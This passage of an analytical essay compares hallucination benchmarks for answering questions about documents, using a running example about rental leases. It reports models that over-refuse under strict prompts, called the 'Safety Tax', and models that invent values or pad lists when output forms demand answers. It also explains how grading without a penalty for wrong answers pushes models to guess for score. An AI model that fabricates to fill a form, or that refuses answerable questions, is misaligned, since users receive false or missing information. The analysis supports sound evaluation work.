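|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.96% | 39.98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.95% | 53.04% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.08% | 26.51% |

Grounding accuracy rose by 23 points from the smallest model to the middle one, but the fabrication rate also rose, by 13 points. The largest model did better on both.

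In RIKER, many models read well yet fabricate often, but none shows the reverse pattern. All 14 models with a grounding accuracy below 88% fabricated on more than 22% of the probes. A result in PFaithBench, however, suggests that good reading isn't necessary for avoiding fabrication. Olmo 3 7B answered only 37.9% of questions correctly with the evidence, yet over-answered on just 12.2% without it. It did this by being extremely cautious, abstaining on 48.4% of the questions it should have answered.

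The correlation also depends on the test. The nearest equivalent in PFaithBench is the correlation between the share of questions a model answers correctly with the evidence and the share it over-answers without it. Zhang and colleagues' averages for the 39 sets of results put this at about +0.14, which is close to none. Differences in general ability may dominate RIKER's results, because its models range from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. PFaithBench has no models above 70 billion, and it includes very cautious models as well as small reasoning models that answer almost everything.

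Reading present facts correctly and not inventing absent ones are therefore related abilities across the models in RIKER, but improving one doesn't reliably improve the other. General ability probably contributes to both. A model that keeps each tenant's details separate will misread fewer rents and will less often fill in a missing deposit with another tenant's. Whether it admits that a detail is missing also depends on how readily it answers, which can differ greatly between models that read equally well.

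Roig goes further and suggests that low fabrication is a separately trained ability, since models in the same family often have similar rates. That is plausible, but the study tested finished models and did not compare their training methods. Rates can also differ within a family. GLM 4.5 fabricated on 1.9% of the probes and GLM 4.7 on 17.6%, although their grounding accuracies differed by less than three points.

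### The trouble with the "Gap"

To identify models that fabricate more than their reading ability would suggest, Roig uses a measure called the Gap:

Gap = grounding accuracy + fabrication rate − 100

The idea is that a model with 90% grounding accuracy should fabricate about 10% of the time. If it fabricates on 50% of the probes, its Gap is +40. Roig calls models with a Gap below +5 well calibrated.

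There is no clear reason to expect the two figures to add up to 100, because they come from different sets of questions. A model that errs on 10% of one set could err on 2% or 30% of the other. Even if the figures were perfectly correlated, they could follow a different straight line from the one where they sum to 100.

The Gap equals the fabrication rate minus the grounding error rate, which is 100 minus grounding accuracy. It is zero whenever the two rates are equal, whether both are 2% or both are 50%. In the 32,000-token results, Granite 4.0 H Micro had a grounding accuracy of 46.33% and a fabrication rate of 53.77%, so its Gap was +0.1. By Roig's cutoff it would be well calibrated, even though it got most of both kinds of question wrong. A system that replied "not stated" to every question would have a Gap of −100.

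The Gap shows which error rate is higher, which can hint at whether a model answers too often or too rarely. It doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes present facts from absent ones.

### Telling facts apart and being ready to answer

Signal detection theory can separate those two things. Psychologists use it to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. A person who always says "I heard it" will catch every tone but also report many that never sounded. Psychologists therefore estimate both how well someone distinguishes the tone from the noise and how readily they say yes.

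As an illustration, suppose that a model has some internal sense of how strongly the documents support an answer, and that it answers whenever this exceeds a threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of present-fact questions it answers. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of probes it answers. Its ability to tell the two apart, called d′ ("d-prime"), is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell present facts from absent ones at all. The threshold, c, is:

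c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c indicates a readiness to answer, and a positive one indicates caution.

If we treat grounding accuracy as a rough hit rate, GLM 4.5 Air has z-scores of z(0.9107) = 1.35 and z(0.0575) = −1.58, which give a d′ of about 2.9. Llama 3.1 70B has z-scores of 1.28 and 0.08, which give a d′ of about 1.2. On this reading, Llama is worse than GLM at distinguishing present facts from absent ones, and it also answers more readily, with a threshold of about −0.7 compared with about +0.1 for GLM.

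The model also lets us estimate the effect of caution alone. If Llama kept its d′ of 1.2 but raised its threshold until it fabricated on 5.75% of the probes, it would answer only 35% of the questions whose facts were present. If GLM kept its d′ but became as ready to answer as Llama, it would fabricate on about 22% of the probes. A Gap of zero corresponds to a threshold of zero, whatever the d′.

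These numbers are only illustrative because grounding accuracy isn't a true hit rate. A misread rent should count as a hit here because the model answered, but it lowers grounding accuracy. Grounding accuracy may also include credit for some correct abstentions.

The correction could be large. Suppose nearly all of Llama's grounding errors were misreadings, so that it answered 99% of the questions about facts present in the document, while all of GLM's errors were refusals. Llama's d′ would then be about 2.2 instead of 1.2, and its threshold would fall to about −1.2. Most of the difference between the models would come from how readily they answer. Telling the misreadings from the refusals would require the raw replies.

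NoMIRACL fits the theory better because its models output only whether an answer is present. Thakur and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt with Mistral 7B. Repeating the instructions at the end produced a hallucination rate of 55.9% and an error rate of 10.3%, while asking for an explanation produced rates of 30.3% and 33.8%. Yet d′ stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 for all four prompts. The changes mostly affected how often the model answered "yes", without making it much better at recognizing when an answer was present.

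### Training a model to notice what is missing

Zhang and colleagues found that training can reduce fabrication without losing correct answers, which would not be possible if it changed only the model's readiness to answer. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its replies. When the evidence was present, the model earned the most for a correct answer and lost points for abstaining. When the evidence was removed, it earned points for abstaining and lost them for answering.

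The gains were large when each training question appeared both with and without its evidence. On single-fact questions, Llama 3.1 8B's over-answering rate fell from 45.4% to 13.7%, and the share it answered correctly when given the evidence rose from 73.4% to 86.2%. Its over-abstention rate rose only slightly, from 6.0% to 7.7%. On questions that needed several facts, over-answering fell from 56.6% to 18.1%, and correct answers rose from 73.8% to 76.4%. The model had become more cautious and also better at telling whether the evidence was present.

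The results were very different when the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources. The researchers trained one version of the same model on answerable questions that needed several facts and unanswerable ones that needed a single fact. It over-answered on 63.4% of the several-fact questions and over-abstained on 61.7% of the single-fact ones. When they swapped the sources, the model over-abstained on 95.6% of the several-fact questions and over-answered on 83.2% of the single-fact ones. It had apparently learned to answer or abstain based on the style of the question or text.

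A lease assistant could develop the same habit if all its training examples about pet deposits came from leases without a pet clause. It might learn to answer "not listed" to every pet deposit question. It would then correctly answer a test question about Okoye but fail to report the $300 in Ruiz's lease. An evaluator can detect this by asking about the same field in leases that do and don't include it.

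Training on unanswerable questions doesn't always help. After Thakur and colleagues trained two models on part of NoMIRACL, Llama 3 8B's error rate on questions with an answer fell from 45.3% to 34.7%, but its hallucination rate rose from 26.8% to 44.7%. Both rates rose for Mistral 7B. This may be partly because NoMIRACL doesn't pair each question with two versions of the evidence, but the researchers also used a different training method and asked only for a yes or an "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues built their training texts the same way as their test texts, so the improvement could be smaller on ordinary documents.

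## What makes a model answer when the documents hold no answer?

Developers train language models partly to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for abstaining. A model can therefore learn during training to guess when it does not know the answer. When a user later gives it documents, the reply format, the instructions and the amount of text in the prompt can make guessing more or less likely.

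### Grading that rewards guessing

When an exam has no penalty for wrong answers, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess, because guessing can only raise the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are in the same position. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its guidelines may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

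Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is better than the 0 points for abstaining when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence, t, the test should set the penalty at:

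L = t ÷ (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70%, it loses an average of 0.2 points and should abstain. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

Supplying documents doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

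Probe questions change the calculation because abstaining can be the right answer to them. Suppose a right reply earns 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right and a is the probability that the documents lack the answer, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns a, so answering scores higher only when p is greater than a. On a test without probes, a is 0 and guessing always scores higher. On a test with probes, a model that has read Ben Okoye's lease and found no pet clause does best to abstain. The grading can still favor a guess that is probably wrong. If there is a 45% chance that his deposit is $300, a 40% chance that the lease doesn't give one and a 15% chance of some other figure, "$300" has the highest expected score.

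Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried.

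The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A model told the penalty for an error still has to estimate how likely it is to make one. These questions came without documents, and the same models might estimate that likelihood better when they can check a document such as a lease.

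The incentive argument identifies the best strategy for a model that maximizes its score, but it doesn't show how much of the fabrication in current models comes from grading. The training experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers some support, since rewarding abstention on questions without evidence sharply reduced over-answering. However, that experiment changed training rewards directly, whereas a public test influences training only through developers' choices.

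Some newer tests reward abstention. In *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents search the web and fill in tables about companies and other subjects. Some cells have no published answer. There, an exact figure scores 0, a wide range with an estimation method scores 0.5, and a justified "not available" scores 1. Among the weaker models, the largest category of error was "hallucinated precision", at 38%.

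The rule still leaves some reason to guess. In cells that do have an answer, a correct range can also earn 0.5, and even a marginally relevant attempt can earn 0.25. An agent that can't tell whether a figure exists may earn 0.5 with a wide range whether or not it does. Xie and colleagues don't tell the agents the scoring rule, so their results don't show whether the agents would abstain more if they knew it. Half marks for a range would be a poor fit for document question answering, because "Okoye's pet deposit is between $200 and $400" has no more support in his lease than "$300" does.

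### Forms with no place for "not stated"

Businesses often have models fill in forms for other software to read. The forms are usually in JSON, which stores each value under a named field, and a schema specifies which fields a form must have and what each may contain. If a lease form requires a number for the pet deposit, no number is correct for Okoye's lease, which doesn't mention one. Even 0 would be wrong, because it would mean that the lease sets the deposit at zero.

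*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the answer format matters by changing only the format and keeping the input and question the same. One set of inputs was social media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the replies themselves. The question was how people had reacted, which nobody could tell from the counts. Models answered in prose, in a form where every field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field. The required fields included a sentiment chosen from a fixed list, several themes and a representative reaction.

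The table gives the share of replies with invented reactions, from 40 trials per figure (53 for Opus on the two forms).

| Model | Prose | Form with an escape option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

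The clearest evidence that format matters comes from GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction in prose but always did in the required form. Adding an escape option removed the problem completely. The difference between prose and the required form is too large for chance to explain, with 95% intervals of 0–13% and 91–100% respectively.

The models could not answer honestly without breaking the required format, and the Claude models handled this differently. In all 40 trials, Haiku refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials, while Sonnet usually filled it in. A refusal avoids false data, but software expecting JSON would treat it as a crash. Haiku's 0% fabrication rate on the form doesn't mean that it is generally careful, because it invented reactions in more than half of its prose replies.

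The required form was a smaller part of the problem for the open-weight models. Most of them invented reactions nearly every time even when they answered in prose, so the form could hardly make them worse, and an escape option rarely helped. Usman also tested five of these models with software that restricts each word to what the schema allows, and made "insufficient evidence" a permitted value. In about 200 trials, the models never used that value for the overall sentiment and never left the themes or the representative reaction empty. They were able to produce it, since they used it 12 times for the level of controversy.

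In a second set of inputs, the models received customer support tickets that recorded a call but had no transcript. In the required form, the sentiment field accepted only values from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers, even though Sonnet had invented details for the social media posts 90% of the time. A fabrication rate for one kind of document may therefore not predict the rate for another well.

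In the control, where the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. So the Claude models weren't simply refusing to fill in forms, and GPT-5.5 could fill in the form accurately when it had the evidence.

Output schemas can also lead models to pad lists. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, and asked for lists of items. When the schema set a minimum length greater than the number of items in the document, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. The schema only stated the minimum, and nothing enforced it.

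Most of the added entries were real text from the document. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three, and Qwen3.5-9B gave the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan", as the third. In the lease example, a form that requires at least four tenants of Harlow Estates might lead a model to add Dev Patel, who rents from Meridian. His name is in the documents, so a check for invented names would miss the error. About half of the added entries in the study would pass a check for whether they occur in the source.

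The remedies had costs or only partly worked. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the padding on average, but they then missed more real items. When software enforced the minimum, allowing the models to write "N/A" reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. Sending the list back with an error message, as some software does automatically, greatly increased padding. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of padded lists rose from 10% to 69%.

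### Could RIKER's own instructions raise its fabrication rates?

RIKER also restricts the format of replies, with instructions such as Roig's example "Reply with only the number". A model that follows this literally when someone asks for Okoye's pet deposit can't reply "not stated", because that isn't a number. Roig doesn't say whether the instructions offer "Unknown" or "N/A".

No one has tested whether the format affects RIKER's fabrication rates. In March, Roig varied other conditions but not the wording of the questions. PhantomFill suggests that format could matter, since GPT-5.5 went from almost never fabricating to constantly fabricating when the format gave it no way to express doubt. But RIKER's instructions are less restrictive than a required field. A model can still write "Unknown", and GLM 4.5 fabricated on fewer than 2% of the probes under the same conditions as the other models.

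A format instruction could change models' rankings as well as their rates, because some models may follow it more literally than others. An evaluator could test this by asking each probe in three ways: with no format instruction, with "Reply with only the number", and with "Reply with only the number, or 'Unknown' if the documents don't give it". Questions about facts that are in the documents should be asked in the same three ways, because otherwise the word "Unknown" would reveal which questions were probes.

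### Telling the model not to make things up

Many developers tell the model in their prompts not to make things up. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this instruction. They inserted made-up facts into Balzac's novel series *La Comédie humaine*, then asked 30 questions at a time. Some answers were stated in the text, some required an inference and some were missing. They tested each model on 100 combinations of text length and fact position, with two prompts for each combination.

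The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer from the text. The stricter prompt added that, if the text neither stated nor implied an answer, the model should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story". It also prohibited assumptions and ended with "Don't make it up."

| Model | Stated facts found: standard prompt | Stated facts found: strict prompt | No fabrication on absent facts: standard prompt | No fabrication on absent facts: strict prompt |
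|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The strict prompt made little difference to Gemini or Claude. DeepSeek fabricated less, with almost no loss in its ability to find facts that were in the text. GPT-5 mini fabricated much less but also missed more of those facts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss the "Safety Tax" and attribute it to over-refusal.

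The strict prompt's drawback was greatest when the text filled GPT-5 mini's whole context window of 272,000 tokens. The prompt raised the model's score on absent facts from 73% to 90%, but lowered the share of stated facts it found from 89% to 72% and its accuracy on questions that required an inference from 88% to 68%. If half of a user's questions concern stated facts and half concern absent ones, 81% of replies are correct with either prompt. The strict prompt is better for a user who asks more often about absent facts, or for whom an invented answer does more harm than a missing one.

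The study can't show which part of the strict prompt mattered, because that prompt both allows the model to abstain and forbids it to invent answers. The standard prompt never mentions abstaining and instructs the model to give a logical answer when the text doesn't state one, so some of the fabrications under that prompt may have been attempts to comply. A third prompt that offered "Not mentioned" without forbidding invention would help to separate the two effects, and might cause fewer refusals.

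A low fabrication rate can also mislead on its own. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili score faithfulness by the absence of fabrication, so a model that refuses every question gets 100%. They call this "Faithfulness Masking". In one test at full length, with the facts clustered near the middle of the text, GPT-5 mini answered none of the stated-fact or inference questions correctly under the strict prompt, yet scored 100% for faithfulness. That result comes from one set of 30 questions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

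Evaluators therefore need to report fabrication and over-refusal together. Suppose a lease assistant's fabrication rate drops from 20% to 5% after a prompt change. If it still answers 95% of the questions about rents stated in the leases, the change is an improvement. If it answers only 60% of them at the same 5% fabrication rate, it will often tell users that a rent is missing when the lease states it.

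An instruction can also lose its effect when the format changes. In an earlier version of the PhantomFill task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. Usman then gave six models a similar instruction along with the required form. Four of them, including GPT-5.5, fabricated as much as before, while phi-4, a small open-weight model, stopped fabricating completely. Opus already fabricated little. Ten trials per model are too few to estimate reliably how often a schema overrides the instruction, but the results are a reason to test a prompt in the format users will receive.

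### Longer collections

Models usually fabricate more when they have more documents to read. The March RIKER study reports each model's lowest fabrication rate across all temperatures and hardware. The lowest of these rates was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000.

These three figures don't trace the decline of one model. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the first two lengths, but Roig didn't test it at 200,000 tokens, where Qwen3 Next 80B did best. The number of models also fell from 35 to 26 and then to 11, because many couldn't take the longer prompts. Following individual models gives a more varied picture:

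| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |

Of the 26 models with results at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more at 128,000 and seven fabricated less. The median change was an increase of about 4 percentage points. All 11 models with results at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000, by a median of about 10 points.

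In an extreme case, GLM 4.6 had one of the lowest fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens but invented answers to about 70% of the probes at 200,000. Tests on short documents alone would not have revealed this problem. Its grounding accuracy also fell, from about 95% to 58%, so the model was failing to read the documents correctly as well as failing to abstain. The January study found a similar collapse, so a fault in one set of questions is unlikely to be the cause.

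These comparisons vary more than length. In January, the collection grew from 10 leases at 32,000 tokens to 60 at 200,000. More tenants mean more similar names and more pet deposits that a model could attach to the wrong person. Roig also generated new questions for each collection, so the probes differ between lengths. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator could keep the same ten leases and probes and add unrelated text.

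The Balzac study comes closer to this, because the extra text was fiction rather than hundreds of similar business records. Under the standard prompt, the four models' scores on absent facts were only 0.5 to 5.2 points lower at full length than their averages over all lengths. Gemini, which has a window of a million tokens, scored half a point lower. This suggests that similar records may cause part of the increase in RIKER, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two studies used different models and questions.

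Roig concludes that models hallucinate "substantially, and unavoidably" when answering questions about documents. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Every model in the RIKER results fabricated some answers, but this does not show that fabrication is unavoidable, since a model that refused every question would never fabricate. The difficulty is abstaining on every probe while still answering the questions that the documents do cover.

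### Temperature and the choice of model

Developers often set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word, to try to reduce fabrication. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Fabrication was lowest at 0 in 42 combinations and at one of the higher temperatures in the other 48. Roig takes this to mean that a temperature of 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

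The counts don't support that conclusion, because they combine three higher settings and compare them with 0 alone. If temperature made no difference, each setting would be best in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, which is 22 or 23. A temperature of 0 was best almost twice as often, so it is a reasonable default for limiting fabrication, though not the best setting for every model. It also makes endless output more likely with long prompts, mainly on aggregation questions.

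Changing the temperature usually makes little difference to how often a model fabricates. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 fabricated on 1.88% of the probes at the temperature that gave its best overall accuracy and on 1.19% at the temperature that minimized fabrication. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 53.04% and 49.50%, so changing the temperature would not bring it close to GLM.

The choice of model matters far more. Fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens ranged from 1.19% to 78.27% across models, even with the best settings for each. Roig finds that a model's family predicts its rate better than its size does, but models within a family also differ. The Qwen models ranged from 7% to 57%, and the three Claude models in PhantomFill each behaved differently. Qwen3 4B fabricated on 57% of the probes, while a later version of the same size did so on 25%.

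## Why count aggregation errors separately from hallucination?

A model can copy Ben Okoye's rent correctly from his lease, say that Orla Finch is not in the documents, and still get Harlow's total rent wrong. In RIKER, that mistake lowers aggregation accuracy but doesn't affect the fabrication rate or the composite faithfulness score. Roig defended this choice in January by calling such errors "synthesis failures, not hallucination in any useful sense". Several other researchers' definitions of hallucination plainly include a wrong total.

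### Five wrong totals

To total Harlow's rents, a model must find every Harlow lease, read the rent in each, keep track of which leases it has counted, and add the figures. The right answer is $3,600. Each wrong answer below comes from a different mistake.

| Answer | What the model did | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | Missed Carla Simms's lease | Finding the documents |
| $5,600 | Included Dev Patel, who rents from Meridian | Finding the documents |
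| $3,300 | Read Simms's $900 as $600 | Reading a value |
| $3,500 | Read all three rents correctly but added them wrongly | Computing |
| $4,700 | Added a fourth lease, at $1,100 a month, that doesn't exist | Fabrication |

Losing track would produce other totals. If the model counted Ana Ruiz's lease twice, for example, it would answer $4,800.

Only the $4,700 answer contains a fabrication, but a reader can't tell that from the number alone. A model that left out Simms and included Patel would also reach $4,700, using three real rents. Likewise, a model could reach $3,300 by assigning Okoye the $1,200 rent from Ruiz's lease. A model that swapped Ruiz's and Okoye's rents would still get the correct total of $3,600.

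A test that compares only the final number with an answer key can show that $4,700 is wrong, but not whether the answer should count toward the fabrication rate.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a model handles each document correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. Its chance of getting a total over n documents right is then:

accuracy = 0.98ⁿ

That gives about 94% for Harlow's three leases, 67% for a landlord with 20 leases and 30% for one with 60. The model's accuracy on each lease is the same in all three cases.

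Counting aggregation errors as hallucinations would make the hallucination rate depend on how many documents each question covers. On a test with equal numbers of single-fact questions and totals, a model that never invents anything might get about 4% of all the questions wrong if each total covers three leases, and about 18% wrong if each covers 20. An evaluator who published these figures as hallucination rates would report a fourfold increase, although the model invented nothing.

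Real errors are seldom independent. If a model often misreads one style of lease, its mistakes will cluster in questions about those leases, and more of its other totals will be right than if the errors were independent. Some questions can also be answered correctly despite a mistake. Harlow has three leases and Meridian has one, so a model that overlooks Simms's lease will still correctly answer that Harlow has more. The formula is therefore a rough guide for sums and counts, and it underestimates accuracy on comparisons.

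### RIKER's aggregation scores at three lengths

In the March results, Qwen3 Coder 480B's aggregation accuracy fell from 93.1% at 32,000 tokens to 60.7% at 200,000. Roig notes that its grounding accuracy was still a reasonable 81.7% at the longer length, though that had fallen too, from 92.9%. The January study has figures for both abilities at all three lengths:

| Model | Grounding accuracy at 32,000 / 128,000 / 200,000 tokens | Aggregation accuracy at the same lengths |
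|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 91.4% / 94.0% / 88.8% | 92.6% / 80.8% / 59.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.2% / 92.3% / 83.5% | 95.5% / 75.5% / 55.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 84.5% / 87.6% / 81.4% | 86.6% / 70.6% / 55.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6% / 83.4% / 75.5% | 87.5% / 51.9% / 46.9% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.6% / 91.4% / 47.3% | 86.6% / 69.1% / 19.6% |

Qwen3 Next's grounding accuracy fell by less than 3 points between the shortest and longest collections, but its aggregation accuracy fell by 33 points. A buyer who looked only at grounding accuracy would expect the model to handle long collections well.

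Some of the loss may come from questions that cover more documents rather than from longer prompts. The longest collection has six times as many leases as the shortest, so a count or sum at 200,000 tokens probably draws on more of them. Qwen3 Coder's March grounding accuracy at that length was 81.7%. If errors on each fact were independent, it would get two facts right 67% of the time and three right 55% of the time. Its actual aggregation accuracy falls between those figures, so compounding errors could account for much of the drop.

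Roig also concluded in January that aggregation accuracy was lower than single-document accuracy for every model. The results at 32,000 tokens contradict this, because nine of the 33 models did better on aggregation. Qwen3 235B scored 95.5% on aggregation and 85.2% on single-document questions. None of the models did better on aggregation at 128,000 or 200,000 tokens.

The January test had only about 55 single-document questions and 44 aggregation questions at the shortest length, which probably explains some of these reversals. In March, with many more questions, only two of the 35 models did better on aggregation, neither by more than a point. Qwen3 235B, which had done better on aggregation in January, now did slightly worse on it. The two scores were still within 3.4 points of each other for all of the top ten models, but weaker models had much larger gaps. Qwen3 14B, for instance, scored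 82.8% on grounding and 43.7% on aggregation. Aggregation therefore becomes harder as the collection grows, but it is not always harder than single-document questions for a strong model with a short collection.

### Replies that never finish

Some failed replies to aggregation questions contain no total. Roig allowed models between 25,000 and more than 100,000 tokens of output, depending on the model and the test, yet some kept generating until they hit the limit. In January this was rare on single-document and probe questions. On aggregation questions, Qwen3 4B Instruct hit the limit 0.3% of the time at a context length of 32,000 tokens, 11.3% at 128,000 and 37.0% at 200,000. From the shortest context length to the longest, the rate rose from zero to 13.3% for Qwen3 Next and from zero to 11.6% for GLM 4.6, while Qwen3 Coder 480B always finished.

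Counting endless replies as failures can make two models look more alike than they are. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next failed 40.4% of the aggregation questions and Qwen3 Coder failed 44.8%. But about a third of Qwen3 Next's failures were endless replies, so it gave a finished but wrong answer to only about 27% of the questions, compared with 45% for Qwen3 Coder. An endless reply wastes time and money, but it doesn't give the user a false total to rely on.

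Endless output is usually less common at higher temperatures. Across all question types at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 14.1% at a temperature of 0 to 2.1% at 1.0. But a reply that finishes isn't necessarily correct. When Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 at 200,000 tokens, its endless replies fell from 184 to 4, and its overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%.

### Where other tests find the errors

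Research before RIKER had already found a gap between models' ability to find facts and their ability to combine them. *RULER* (2024) tested 17 models with prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models were perfect at finding a planted sentence in a long text, but almost all got worse at other tasks, including aggregation, as the prompts grew. One aggregation task gives a model a long list of words and asks for the most frequent ones. According to *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), which adapts the task to 26 languages, each correct word appears 30 times and each of the others three times, or 20 and 10 times in a harder version. The prompt contains every word the model needs, so the model can fail just by miscounting. The models in *RULER* are now several generations old, but later tests have found the same weakness in stronger ones.

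*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on items that are easy to judge one at a time. Each prompt is filled with short texts, and the model is asked, for example, which category is most common, how many texts belong to it, or how the mix changes after a certain date. The model has to categorize each text itself. To keep that step easy, the researchers removed every text that two modest models had both miscategorized. Most models tested still scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in identifying the relevant texts and combining the results, not in judging each text.

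The decline was similar with real conversations. This part of the test uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show whose fans had recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand. The questions cover one to 24 episodes, or up to 1.3 million tokens.

*Oolong* also reports a failure much like RIKER's endless replies. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, scored below random guessing on the short texts. Of 2,400 sampled reasoning traces, 56% reached no answer. The model apparently tried to categorize every text before deciding which ones mattered, and ran out of space. About a quarter of the traces included debate about whether the task was feasible. More reasoning helped GPT-5-nano, a small model, only on shorter prompts. Beyond 64,000 tokens, its high and low reasoning settings scored about the same.

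*LongBench Pro* (2026) also reports a significant gap between models' ability to retrieve information and to aggregate it. Models averaged 63.5 on finding evidence, but below 49 on tasks that require keeping track of a consistent state over a long text. *CorpusQA* (2026) extends aggregation questions to collections of up to 10 million tokens and, like RIKER, computes the right answers from structured data. It criticizes earlier tests for assuming that a few passages will contain all the evidence. That assumption fails for a question about Harlow's total if Harlow has hundreds of leases.

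The evidence can also be scattered within a single document. *XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions about professional documents such as annual reports, regulations and technical manuals, with an average of 297 pages per question. Only 165 of the questions involve more than one document, but 1,103 need evidence from more than one page. *XL-DocBench* reports that current systems still struggle when the evidence is spread over several pages.

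Few of the errors seem to come from arithmetic. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) tested six models on 268 three-step questions. A model has to identify a subject, such as a mountain, from clues, find one or more of its properties, such as its height, and use them in a calculation, such as the air pressure at that height. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, identifying the right subject 86% of the time but giving the right answer only 20% of the time.

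Wrong property values accounted for 39% to 64% of the failures, depending on the model. Pure calculation errors made up 15% of Opus's failures and 20% of Llama 4 Maverick's, but no more than 2.4% for any of the other four models. These shares could be too low, because the researchers couldn't tell a wrong value from a wrong formula in up to 32% of a model's failures.

Accuracy also fell as the questions needed more facts. It averaged 19% when a question involved one subject and one property, 11% with one subject and two properties, and 7% with at least two of each. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, though questions with more parts may also be harder in other ways.

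*DRBENCHER* is only indirect evidence about document question answering. Lee and colleagues designed the questions for agents that browse the web, but in this evaluation the models took the values from parametric knowledge, which is a poor source for exact figures. A model with the leases in its prompt should get more of the values right, so arithmetic slips could make up a larger share of its errors. Each question also involves only a few values, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can keep track of 20 leases.

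### The case for calling a wrong total a hallucination

Suppose Harlow's owner asks a model for the total rent to put in a loan application. The model might answer "$2,700", which omits a real lease, or "$4,700", which includes an invented one. Both answers would sound equally confident, the owner couldn't see the error in either, and either figure would make the application false. If a hallucination rate is meant to measure how often a model will confidently mislead users, it should count both kinds of error.

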